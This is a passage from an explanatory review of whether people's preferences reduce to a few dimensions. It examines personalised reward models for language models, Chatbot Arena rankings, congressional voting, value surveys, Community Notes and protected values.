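Eldagla and colleagues found a flaw in how LoRe's published code prepares the answers. Rejected answers had brackets and quotation marks around them in both the training and test data, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation alone. Held-out accuracy was about 98% with the flaw. It fell to about 59% after Eldagla and colleagues formatted preferred and rejected answers the same way, which is no better than the unmodified reward model on which LoRe builds.

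They also corrected an error in LoRe's reference direction. LoRe's code is supposed to keep the basis close to the direction along which the original reward model scores answers, but it loaded that model in a way that discarded the scoring layer, so it used a column from an internal layer instead.

The published figure is 71.0%, which matches neither 98% nor 59%. Eldagla and colleagues report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that the preprocessing flaw affected the published accuracies, but how it led to 71.0% is unclear. A single direction is enough to detect the brackets, so a common reward trained on the same files should have benefited as much as LoRe did, but its published figure is only 62.5%. Whatever the explanation, the PRISM result is weak evidence that people differ along a few dimensions.

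### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues then made the comparison missing from the earlier tests. After fitting a model with their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, they set every user's deviation from the shared direction to zero and measured the change in accuracy. They did this on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a dataset from a study with 15,000 participants in five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 people who had each judged at least 50 pairs in English, with a median of 225 pairs per person.

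On Community Alignment, the original reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices and the fitted model about 67%. The whole improvement came from the shared direction. The deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, a loss of about six of the 9,010 held-out choices, which is indistinguishable from zero.

On both datasets, a person's own direction predicted their choices about as well as a direction fitted to somebody else. The contribution was still −0.0012 ± 0.0024 without the penalty on large deviations, which might have shrunk them too much. Restricting the analysis to the people with the most data didn't help either, whether that meant the 141 people with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

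The corrected version of LoRe scored 3.2 points below the original reward model. It fitted 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones, so it had mostly memorised the training data. It nearly matched the original reward model with one basis function, when LoRe can't represent differences between users, and did worse with more basis functions.

Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether a few answers are enough to adapt to a new person, which is the main practical promise of these methods. They learned the basis and the shared direction from 140 people, then fitted only a deviation for each of the other 60.

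| Comparisons from each new person | Shared direction alone | Shared direction plus deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adaptation never improved accuracy. With five or ten comparisons it lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, though results varied by about as much between runs. But the shared direction worked well for people it had not been fitted to, and beat the original reward model's accuracy of 63.8%.

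This shared direction transferred poorly from one dataset to another. When Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves, the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction (67.0% and 67.2%). But the direction from PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, fewer than the original reward model did. The two datasets have different participants, prompts and answers, and the study doesn't show which of these differences matters. A system that has learned the preferences people share in one setting may therefore not have learned the ones they share in another.

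### Planted preferences

A method may find no personal differences either because there are none or because it can't detect them. Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could detect such differences by planting some in two datasets and trying to recover them.

The researchers began with 60 artificial users who liked and disliked various concepts, mostly stylistic ones, along ten axes. At least two users preferred different answers in 37% of the distinct pairs. A single direction for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. For the real participants, the difference was about zero. Even with these artificial users, the method matched only about half of them to the correct planted direction.

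The second control used the actual PRISM answers. Eldagla and colleagues chose a direction in the embeddings, removed any preference the data already contained along it, and added an artificial one that favoured the direction in one group of users and its opposite in the other. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the added preference to 83% with it. So 15 pairs per user can be enough to find a difference between people, at least if it is large.

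The planted differences were very large. Even the weakest was half as long as the typical difference between two answers' embeddings. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is typically 1/64 of its length, so the weakest planted difference was about 32 times as large as a typical component. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed weaker preferences.

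Both controls also have a limitation that more data wouldn't remove. The researchers calculated the artificial preferences from the embeddings themselves, so the embeddings were certain to contain the information needed to recover them. Real people disagree about answers for reasons that the embeddings may not represent. The embeddings came from one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, whose developers trained it to give each answer the same score for everybody. Nothing in that training favours preserving distinctions on which people disagree.

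There is some evidence for this concern. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in a single concept, and recorded the direction from one answer's embedding to the other's. The directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. All 11 concepts together had an effective rank of only 3.48. If two people disagree about values but agree about safety, a weighted sum of such embeddings can hardly express the difference. Barreto and colleagues found something similar with their simulated users. A model that was first trained without distinguishing between raters, and then adapted only in its last layer, did no better than a model with no personalisation. The version that learned its features from data identifying each rater did much better.

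Reward Basis Decomposition is a preprint, and its results cover two datasets and one reward model. The ± figures describe variation between fits, not between samples of people, and a different 200 participants might show more disagreement. Keeping only English judgements may also have removed some of the variety among the five countries. The study is good evidence that a few weights on this reward model's embeddings add nothing useful for these participants, but weaker evidence about what the participants want.

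### Rankings by Chatbot Arena users

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes into an overall ranking of models. The study calculated a separate ranking for each of the 115 users, out of 13,383 in the dataset, who had cast at least 25 votes. It then measured how closely each user's ranking matched the overall one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

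Gârbacea and colleagues found that the average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking depended on how they calculated the rankings. With Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts scores after each contest, it was 0.43. With the Bradley–Terry model, it was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide to what most users prefer.

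But a ranking of 20 models requires far more votes than these users cast. The users averaged 59 queries each, and every vote involves two models, so each model took part in about six comparisons per user. For a user with 25 votes, each model took part in an average of 2.5. A ranking based on so few comparisons would differ from the overall one even if all users had the same preferences.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose all users have identical preferences, and a model one standard deviation above average beats an average model 65% of the time. That corresponds to a spread of 0.6 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Estimating a model's score from n comparisons adds an error of at least about √(4/n), so the correlation between a user's ranking and the true one is at most about

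0.6 / √(0.6² + 4/n)

If users agreed, the expected correlation in this example would be 0.59 with six comparisons per model and 0.43 with 2.5. The observed Elo correlation of 0.43 is at the bottom of this range, and tied votes would lower the range. If the models differ more in quality than the example assumes, noise would lower the correlation less, and 0.43 would be better evidence that users disagree. Gârbacea and colleagues test whether the correlations differ from zero, but the relevant comparison is with the correlation expected if users agreed.

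The Bradley–Terry result is too low for this explanation, but it comes from the same votes as the Elo result. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths individual preferences towards the aggregate. Yet each user's Elo ratings start at the same value for every model and change only with that user's own votes. Nothing in the calculation pulls them towards the overall ranking, so the positive correlation must come from how the users voted. Bradley–Terry scores are unreliable with so little data. If a language model wins all its comparisons, its best-fitting score is infinite, and in three evenly matched comparisons there is a one in four chance that a model will win all or lose all. It is safer to treat the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 as a sign of a problem with the method than as a measure of how much users differ.

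Users also asked about different things. One user's queries were mainly about history and government, while another's ranged over more than 20 topics. A programmer and a novelist could judge answers by the same standards and still rank the models differently if one model is better at code and another at fiction. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each user's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of their queries. Their error was 35% lower for Elo ratings and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry ratings than when they predicted the average ratings for everyone. However, they tested this on only 18 users and chose the design of their networks by how well it did on those same users, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new users.

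Some of the disagreement between users may well be real, but the study doesn't separate it from noise and differences in topic. It also doesn't count the dimensions along which users differ, and their rankings could diverge whether there is one or fifty.

### Two explanations for finding no differences

The result from Reward Basis Decomposition has two possible explanations. These participants may have agreed about what makes a good answer, apart from random inconsistency. The table of deviations would then be close to zero, with no dimensions worth fitting. Differences between people would be as compact as possible, but a personalised reward model would have nothing to learn. Alternatively, the participants may have differed in ways that the data or the embeddings could not capture, in which case the number of dimensions remains unknown.

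A real difference between people can barely improve predictions when each person supplies few comparisons. Suppose half of a population chooses the longer of two answers 55% of the time and the other half chooses the shorter one 55% of the time. A common reward predicts 50% of their choices. A system given each person's type would predict 55%, but in practice it has to infer the type from that person's earlier choices. With 15 comparisons per person, it infers the type correctly for 65% of people and predicts 51.5% of choices. With 135, about what the typical Community Alignment participant supplied for training, it infers the type correctly for 88% and predicts 53.8%.

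A difference of this kind would probably have been visible on Community Alignment if it had affected most comparisons and the embeddings had represented it. But if it matters in only one comparison out of ten, the system has just 13 or 14 useful comparisons per person. Personalisation then raises overall accuracy by about 0.14 percentage points, which is less than the 0.19-point variation between fits. A preference that rarely affects comparisons can therefore be consistent, and important to the person who holds it, without noticeably improving average accuracy.

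Researchers could distinguish agreement from undetected differences without using embeddings at all. They would show the same pair of answers to many people, and show it to each person again after enough time for them to have forgotten it. Let q again be the probability that a given person prefers the first answer. If a person's two choices are independent, they match with probability E[q² + (1 − q)²], where E is the average over people. The choices of two different people match with probability E[q]² + (1 − E[q])². Subtracting the second from the first gives

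agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of q

Suppose that, when shown the same pair of options again, people repeat their own choice 80% of the time but match another person's choice only 70% of the time. If q is a person's probability of choosing the first option, the variance of q is then 0.05, so people differ in their preferences about this pair. If both figures are 80%, everybody has the same q, and people disagree only because each person chooses inconsistently.

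Having many people judge the same pair of responses would measure how much they differ about that pair, but not how many dimensions their differences have. To measure that, researchers would need the same people to judge the same large set of pairs, so that they could see whether disagreement on one pair predicts disagreement on others. Jester's data is similar, since its users all rated the same ten jokes. PRISM can't be used this way because its participants judged responses to different prompts.

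## Whether political and moral attitudes reduce to a few dimensions

Members of a legislature, unlike the participants in PRISM, all judge the same long list of options. Their votes form a table with a row for each member, a column for each roll call (a recorded vote) and a yes or no in each cell. Analysts of the US Congress find only one or two dimensions in its voting records. Several well-known questionnaires about values also produce only a few dimensions, but ordinary voters' survey answers reduce to a few dimensions much less well.

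### Votes in the US Congress

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE in the 1980s to estimate legislators' positions from their roll-call votes. Like PAL, it is an ideal-point model, and it treats each roll call as a choice between two points, one for yes and one for no. With one dimension, legislators are placed on a line that each roll call divides in two, and the model predicts that everyone on one side votes yes and everyone on the other votes no. According to Heidenreich's summary of Poole and Rosenthal's 1985 paper, a single liberal–conservative dimension correctly classified about 80% of the choices in the House and Senate.

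Many votes are lopsided, so a model can score well by always predicting that a member votes with the majority. Voteview's *Optimal Classification Scores* include a measure that allows for this. They come from a related method, which looks directly for the positions that get the most votes right. Two dimensions correctly classify 88.0% of 15.7 million choices, leaving out roll calls on which the minority was below 2.5%. The measure compares the model's errors with the number of minority votes, which is the number of errors that always predicting the majority would make:

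(minority votes − model's errors) / minority votes = 0.64

The two-dimensional model makes about 1.88 million errors, 64% fewer than always predicting the majority would. Always predicting the majority gets every minority vote wrong, so there must have been about 5.25 million minority votes, and this method would have been right 66.5% of the time.

The importance of the second dimension has changed over time. In the middle of the twentieth century, civil rights divided legislators along a line largely independent of the liberal–conservative one. In recent Congresses, a single score accounts for most votes. American politicians' values presumably did not become simpler over that period, which suggests that the number of dimensions depends on how parties organise conflict as well as on what legislators care about.

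### Maps of values

Since the early 1980s, the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarise the differences between countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy and tolerance.

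*Exploring the Unknown* (2011) reports that two dimensions accounted for over half of the variance between countries in more than 20 variables. They account for about 70% of it on a shorter list of ten indicators. The World Values Survey concludes that human belief systems "boil down to these two major dimensions of cross-cultural variation".

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Concern for others is opposite personal success and power, and openness to change is opposite security and tradition. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (2021), Schwartz and Cieciuch tested a version with 19 values on 53,472 people. Their questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups.

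Even if values can be arranged in a circle on a plane, two numbers may not be enough to describe a person's values. Suppose the 19 values are evenly spaced around the circle and the correlation between any two is 0.3 times the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours then correlate at 0.28 and near-opposites at −0.30. The circle reproduces the order of the correlations perfectly, but its two dimensions explain only 37% of the variance between people. The rest is specific to single values, so two people at the same place on the circle can still differ considerably in how much they value tradition, for example.

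The circle also leaves out much of what people have in common. According to Resonate's *Cross-Cultural Evidence for the Theory of Basic Values*, a help page from a consumer-data company, individuals differ substantially in how important they consider each value, but societies largely agree on the ranking. This shared ranking corresponds to the diners' mean row.

The best-known instrument for moral judgement is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues published in 2011. It groups moral concerns under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution), bringing the number of foundations to six.

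### The opinions of ordinary voters

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most voters lack an organised set of political opinions. People's views on one issue did little to predict their views on another, and many changed their answers, apparently at random, when asked again.

Other researchers blamed the survey questions, arguing that firm and well-organised opinions will look unstable and unrelated if a survey measures them badly. Christopher Achen made this argument in 1975. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder attributed much of the apparent weakness of people's opinions to measurement error. They combined many questions on the same broad area into one scale so that errors in the separate answers would tend to cancel out. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, likewise conclude that accounts of public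 opinion have overstated its instability and incoherence.

The dispute conflated two questions, whether opinions are stable and whether a few dimensions organise them. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (2018), separated them using surveys by David Broockman. In January 2014, 1,137 Americans answered 13 questions about policies such as taxes, gun control and immigration, and 513 of them answered the same questions again about six weeks later. Each question's middle option was the status quo. The options on either side matched the typical positions of the two parties, and the options beyond those were more extreme.

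Lauderdale and colleagues model person i's underlying answer to question j in survey t as a sum of three parts:

answer = βⱼθᵢ + νᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here θᵢ is the person's position on a single ideological dimension, and βⱼ measures how strongly that dimension affects answers to question j. The term νᵢⱼ is the person's lasting opinion on that question that ideology does not predict, and εᵢⱼₜ is whatever changes between surveys. The three parts are independent by assumption, so their variances add up to the total variance.

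| Part | How it shows in the data | Average share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | The person's other answers predict it | 14% (11–17%) |
| Stable idiosyncrasy | It recurs in the second survey, but other answers don't predict it | 42% (38–45%) |
| Instability | It does not recur | 45% (41–48%) |

If every question had these average shares, a person's underlying answers to two different questions would correlate at about 0.14. Their answers to the same question in the two surveys would correlate at 0.14 + 0.42 = 0.56. The difference is the stable idiosyncrasy, which cannot be identified from a single survey.

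By the same numbers, measurement error can explain only part of Converse's results. Removing all instability would raise the correlation between two questions from 0.14 to 0.14/0.56 = 0.25, which is still weak.

Averaging many questions has a much larger effect. Two scales of ten questions each would correlate at

0.14 / (0.14 + 0.86/10) = 0.62

This is partly because averaging cancels errors, but averaging also cancels lasting opinions that are specific to one question. Someone who firmly supports higher taxes and firmly opposes unions ends up near the middle of an economic scale, just like someone with no opinion on either. People can therefore have many separate opinions even when broad scales correlate strongly.

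A one-dimensional model misses the 42% of variation that comes from stable but idiosyncratic opinions. If 13 questions each had the average shares, the first dimension would explain 31% of the variance in stable opinions. The effective dimensionality, calculated by applying the entropy formula to the eigenvalues, would be 10.4 out of a possible 13. These figures partly follow from the assumption that idiosyncratic opinions on different questions are unrelated. When Lauderdale and colleagues added a second ideological dimension, ideology's share rose from 14% to 24%, so some of the variation that had looked idiosyncratic did have a pattern. More than half of the stable variation still remained outside both dimensions.

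A single dimension fits opinions on some policies much better than on others. Ideology mattered most for opinions on Medicare, taxes, social security and health care. Opinions on immigration were the most idiosyncratic and among the most stable. Opinions on unions were the least stable.

The result also depends on who answers. Among people who scored above the median on political knowledge, ideology explained 23% of the variation, compared with 12% among the rest. The dimension itself also differed between the groups. Opinions on guns and unions were the best predictors of other opinions in the less knowledgeable group, but some of the worst in the more knowledgeable group. A single shared basis would therefore describe one of these groups poorly.

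The estimates vary somewhat with the scale. When Lauderdale and colleagues counted only the direction of the change a person wanted, not its size, ideology's share rose to 20% and instability's share fell by the same amount. They also warn that less prominent issues would probably show less ideology, less stable idiosyncrasy and more instability. The study measured stability over a period of six weeks.

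*Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty, 2025) concludes from repeated surveys of the same people in Britain that idiosyncratic opinions are widespread and significantly shape political choices. If that is right, dropping the idiosyncratic part of voters' opinions discards some of what they act on.

### Why legislators and countries look simpler than people

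Broockman also surveyed state legislators. Lauderdale and colleagues estimated that, on the issues that both groups answered questions about, ideology accounted for 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens. Because the same method and largely the same questions give very different results for the two groups, roll calls are a poor guide to how many dimensions the public's attitudes have.

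Party discipline is one reason to expect few dimensions in roll-call votes. Suppose two parties of equal size oppose each other on ten issues, and each member's opinion on each issue is independent of party and of the member's other opinions. Members follow the party line on 80% of votes and their own opinions on the rest. Half of the rest will match the party line by chance, so party alone predicts 90% of votes, although the members' opinions have ten dimensions. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) summarises the general point, which John Aldrich, Jacob Montgomery and David Sparks made in 2014: when parties are strongly polarised, one dimension can fit the votes well even if legislators differ on several underlying issues.

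Legislators also vote only on what reaches the floor, and questions that would split a party may never get there. Heidenreich notes that Poole and Rosenthal's 1985 analysis found majority leaders positioning proposals to improve their chances of passing. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* (Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl, 2015) analysed votes from 1955 to 2008 separately by bill and by policy area, and found that the level at which votes are grouped also affects the number of dimensions observed.

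Party discipline and agenda control cannot be the whole explanation, because the legislators in Broockman's study were answering a survey rather than voting. Politicians may learn which opinions go together in their party, or parties may select candidates who already hold them. In either case, politicians' opinions really are more compact than the public's, so they don't show how compactly the public's opinions can be modelled.

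Averaging answers by country can also make attitudes look simpler than they are among individuals. Suppose people in many countries answer ten questions. A country's position on one axis accounts for 10% of the variation in each answer, while the other 90% is personal and unrelated from one question to the next. Among individuals, the first factor explains 19% of the variance. If an analyst averages the answers of 1,000 people in each country, the personal variation almost cancels out, and the first factor explains 99% of the variance between countries. The axis is real, but it still accounts for only 10% of the variation in individuals' answers to each question.

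The Inglehart–Welzel axes show a milder version of the same effect. When Inglehart and Wayne Baker analysed the ten indicators in 2000, the two axes explained about 70% of the variance between countries but only about 40% among individuals. Two factors would explain 20% even if the ten indicators were unrelated, so individuals' values do have some of this structure, though much less than country averages do.

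The dimensions on which countries differ may not describe differences between the people within them. *Are Individual-Level and Country-Level Value Structures Different?* (2010) recounts that the psychologist Geert Hofstede found four dimensions of values when he compared countries, but no matching dimensions when he compared individuals. If a developer used the country-level dimensions to set an assistant's weights for a user, those weights would describe the average citizen of the user's country.

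### How far the questions determine the factors

A questionnaire can reveal only the dimensions its questions cover, and usually only those covered by several questions. Researchers commonly keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is above 1, the variance of a single standardised question. Six questions about loyalty, each pair correlating at 0.4, give a factor with an eigenvalue of 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3. A single question about the treatment of animals, uncorrelated with the rest, gives an eigenvalue of exactly 1 and is not kept as a factor, however strongly people disagree about it. The same disagreement would count as a moral dimension if the questionnaire had five more questions about animals that correlated as the loyalty questions do.

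The criteria for choosing questions can make this worse. Schwartz (1994) quotes the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who wanted the 36 values in an earlier survey to be "reasonably comprehensive and universally applicable". Requiring universal values makes it easier to compare countries, but it excludes values that matter intensely to only a few people, which are the most likely to need their own dimensions.

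Researchers still can't produce whatever factors they like. Respondents might have answered the equality and proportionality questions in the same way, and then separating them would not have added a factor. Schwartz's circle could have failed to appear in most of the 49 groups. Because such patterns recur, they are good evidence about how people answer these questions, but they are weak evidence about how many dimensions values have, since each new sample answers a list that the same researchers wrote. The change from five moral foundations to six came from rewriting the questionnaire, and there is little reason to think people acquired a new moral concern between 2011 and 2023.

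A better test would use material that wasn't written to measure any particular dimension and predict judgements on topics left out of the analysis. The fact-checking system on the social network X comes close to this.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, lets users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model behind this rule. It predicts user u's rating of note n as

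rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

where μ is a general average, i_u is the user's leniency, and i_n is the note's appeal to everyone. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint by the note's, each a single number that the model learns from the ratings alone. In the terms used for the diners, i_n belongs to the mean row and f_u · f_n is a personal deviation. A personalised recommender would use the deviation to show people notes they agree with. Community Notes estimates it in order to remove it, and then ranks notes by i_n.

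Suppose users in two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, leniency is zero, μ is 0.3, and we ignore the penalties on large numbers. All of the first camp but only 20% of the second find note A helpful, while 75% of each camp find note B helpful. If 90 of A's 100 raters come from the first camp, 92% of its ratings are favourable. But the model weights the two camps equally, so A's appeal is (1 + 0.2)/2 − 0.3 = 0.30, and the difference between the camps is attributed to a viewpoint of 0.4. B has an appeal of 0.45 and a viewpoint of zero. The original threshold for publication was 0.40, so X would publish B and not A. An earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be favourable, would have published A and not B.

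*Birdwatch* penalised the intercepts five times as heavily as the viewpoints. The model therefore explains ratings by viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high intercept i_n only if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) likewise describes notes that divide people as having a large viewpoint and a small intercept, and notes that unite them as having the reverse.

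The shared term also predicts how people other than the raters respond to notes. In a survey of Twitter users outside the programme, notes selected by this kind of model reduced agreement with misleading posts by 41%, compared with 22% for notes selected by the 84% rule. Their perceived helpfulness was also higher than under the simpler rules, by about three percentage points among Democrats and about ten among Republicans, so one number for viewpoint was enough to find notes with wider appeal.

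One dimension may not be enough to describe the disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second viewpoint dimension, but it reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, and they kept one dimension to avoid overfitting. They had 3,261 raters at the time and expected to add dimensions as the data grew. Andreou and Sirivianos have since refitted the model with 531,000 raters, 718,000 notes and 55.7 million ratings. The last column of the table converts their errors into shares of the variance that the intercepts leave unexplained.

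| Viewpoint dimensions | Error on held-out ratings | Additional variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.3% |

They interpreted the first dimension as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. When they shuffled the ratings at random as a control, the fitted model still divided its variance equally between two dimensions, but those dimensions no longer predicted held-out ratings. This shows why they relied on held-out ratings rather than on how the variance was divided.

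Andreou and Sirivianos also tested whether the dimensions carry over to new subjects. They set aside all notes on COVID and Ukraine, learned each rater's two numbers from eight other topics, and froze them. They then used half of the ratings on the excluded topics to place those notes, and predicted the other half. The raters' two numbers explained about half of the variance left after the intercepts, on topics that had played no part in estimating them. For both topics the second number contributed more than the first. (It is uncertain whether this second number measures institutional trust, because it correlated about equally with both of the original dimensions.)

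This is the strongest evidence here that a system with a good shared model can describe a person's political judgements with a few numbers. But it covers only one kind of judgement, whether a correction is helpful, and only people who chose to rate notes on a polarised platform. In the main test, 59% of the variance left after the intercepts was still unexplained with three dimensions. Some of that is presumably careless rating and some is lasting opinion about particular subjects, but the two can't be distinguished without repeat ratings of the same notes.

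A one-dimensional model also cannot distinguish a note that people at one end of the second dimension find helpful from a note that nobody likes much. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divide left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that adding the dimension would not by itself change these decisions, because the most divisive notes have a low i_n in both models.

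### Cultural values and chatbot answers

Before building the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether the Inglehart–Welzel axes could help a language model adapt to users in different countries (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). They surveyed 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Every participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as how to overcome stage fright, and chose among four answers to each. For 70% of the requests, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of one axis, a third was balanced, and the last was a Llama model's default answer.

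The distributions of scores looked similar across countries, so the axes did not explain differences between them. The researchers suggest this is because the requests were not political. The original axes came from questions about God, abortion and national pride, and a country's position on those need not predict what kind of help its citizens prefer with a speech.

Participants' scores varied widely within each country. The researchers interpret this as substantial diversity of preferences, but chance alone could produce much of it. If the two axes had equal numbers of requests, each participant saw about seven per axis. The main analysis leaves out choices of the default answer, which Americans made 61% of the time, so a typical American has fewer than three choices left per axis. With so few choices, someone who picked at random among answers scored 0, 0.5 and 1 would typically get an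 average about 0.25 above or below 0.5. Indifferent participants could therefore produce a wide spread of scores around the middle, as could participants with firm and differing values.

The study's findings about models are firmer, and they are relevant to what preference data can reveal. Across 21 language models, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included one that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included one that leaned towards survival values. Asking a single model to write four answers reflecting diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

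Zhang, Milli and colleagues then had an automated judge choose answers to the PRISM prompts according to one value, such as tradition, and trained models on the choices. PRISM's original answers hardly differed on the value, so models trained on choices between them barely learned it, even though it determined every choice. They beat untrained models on that value about as often as chance would predict. Models trained on choices between the more varied answers won around 70–90% of the time.

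The uniformity of the answers may therefore be one reason Eldagla and colleagues found no useful personal differences in PRISM. It explains their similar result on Community Alignment less well, because three of the four opening answers in each conversation there came from the more varied method.

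## Whether high-stakes choices reduce to weights on a few features

Wrongly predicting which joke or chatbot answer someone prefers does little harm. Mistakes about choices involving life, health or large sums of money can do more harm, and people may also make these choices differently. Many people say that some things have no price, but in a weighted sum with finite weights, enough of one good, such as money, always makes up for any loss of another.

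### Values that people refuse to trade

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) describe values that people refuse to trade off, especially against money. They propose that these values come from rules about actions, so someone who holds such a value objects to taking part in a transaction, not just to its results. Lim and Baron give "do not kill" and "do not harm the environment" as examples of such rules. According to Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs*, people asked what their children are worth in money find the question offensive, not just hard to answer.

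A person with a protected value acts as if it had infinite utility, but Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. If two protected values conflict, such as a life and an ancient forest, both have infinite utility, so we can't add up utilities to decide which to save. Comparing utilities also can't rank a certain rescue above a one-in-a-million chance of one, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite.

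People may also hold their values less absolutely than they claim. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people react to taboo trade-offs with outrage but often go along with the same trade-off when somebody presents it as routine or tragic. Baron and Leshner assume that people violate their protected values in practice, but add that this doesn't make the values irrelevant to public policy.

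Still, protected values affect how people choose. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, participants chose between acting and not acting in environmental scenarios, with outcomes described in positive or negative terms. The wording swayed participants who had few protected values but not those who had strong ones. Treating a value as a rule can therefore make someone's choices easier to predict. People with protected values also seem to care less about quantities, such as how many species an action saves, which is hard to represent with a weighted sum. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* replicated this finding with one of the two methods it used to measure preferences.

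### A rule written as a weight

Suppose someone follows the rule "never trade a life for money". Between two options, they choose the one with fewer deaths, and they look at the money only if the deaths are equal. This is a lexical rule, because a dictionary orders words the same way, looking at the second letter only if the first letters match. Now compare the rule with a weighted sum,

reward = money − K × deaths

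If no two options differ by more than $1 million, any weight K above a million on each life gives the same choices as the lexical rule. A K of 1.5 million would fail once $2 million was at stake, and no finite K works for every amount. Replacing the amount of money, m, with m/(m + 1) solves this, because m/(m + 1) increases with m but never reaches 1, so a K of 1 is always enough. A lexical rule about whole lives is therefore compatible with a weighted sum of two features.

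Risks of death are harder to capture with a fixed weight than certain deaths are. Suppose a rule forbids accepting any extra risk of death for money, and the options differ in risk by as little as one in a million and in money by up to $1,000. The weight on a death, K, must then exceed $1 billion. If the differences in risk can be arbitrarily small, no K is large enough, and the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no numerical score of any form can represent such an ordering. However, hardly anyone lives by this rule, since it would forbid driving to a better-paid job.

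On a finite set of options, a protected value need not raise the number of dimensions, but K, the weight on saving lives, is hard to learn. A choice depends on the difference between two options, and if nobody's life is at stake in either, K is multiplied by zero. Even a thousand such choices therefore give no information about K. A fitting method that penalises large weights will set K to zero, since this doesn't reduce accuracy, and the fitted reward will then be higher for saving a dollar than for saving a life.

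A shared model can supply K for a new user, but only if other people's choices revealed it. Even choices with lives at stake may reveal only part of it. If someone refuses 20 offers of up to $1,000 to let a stranger die, any K well above $1,000 fits their answers. Researchers cannot tell from those answers whether the person would never accept or would accept $50,000. To find out, they would have to keep raising the offer, and Fiske and Tetlock expect that kind of question to cause offence.

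### What a fitted set of weights can show

Fitting weights to people's choices shows how well a few features predict those choices, but not how many dimensions people differ along. Suppose 1,000 people all use the same five features, and each person's five weights are unrelated to one another. The features predict every choice, but people differ along five dimensions, as many as the features allow. If everyone had identical weights, the features would predict just as well, but people would not differ along any dimension. To learn whether people would make the same choices again, researchers also have to ask them twice.

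The design of an experiment also limits how many dimensions it can find, as it did for the simulated users built from ten reward models. If a researcher describes patients by four features and assumes that each participant adds them up with personal weights, the analysis can find at most four dimensions, even if participants care about many other things.

### Dilemmas on the road

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when every option kills somebody. By October 2017 it had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues found the strongest support for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These are averages, so they describe the shared part of people's values.

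Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used the same data to model individuals. The dilemmas involve 20 kinds of character, such as an old man or a female doctor. Kim and colleagues redescribed the characters and their circumstances by 18 features, such as being old, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. Each respondent has a weight for each feature, and the weighted sums serve as rewards in the Bradley–Terry model. The model assumes that a respondent's weights come from a bell curve for their group:

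w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

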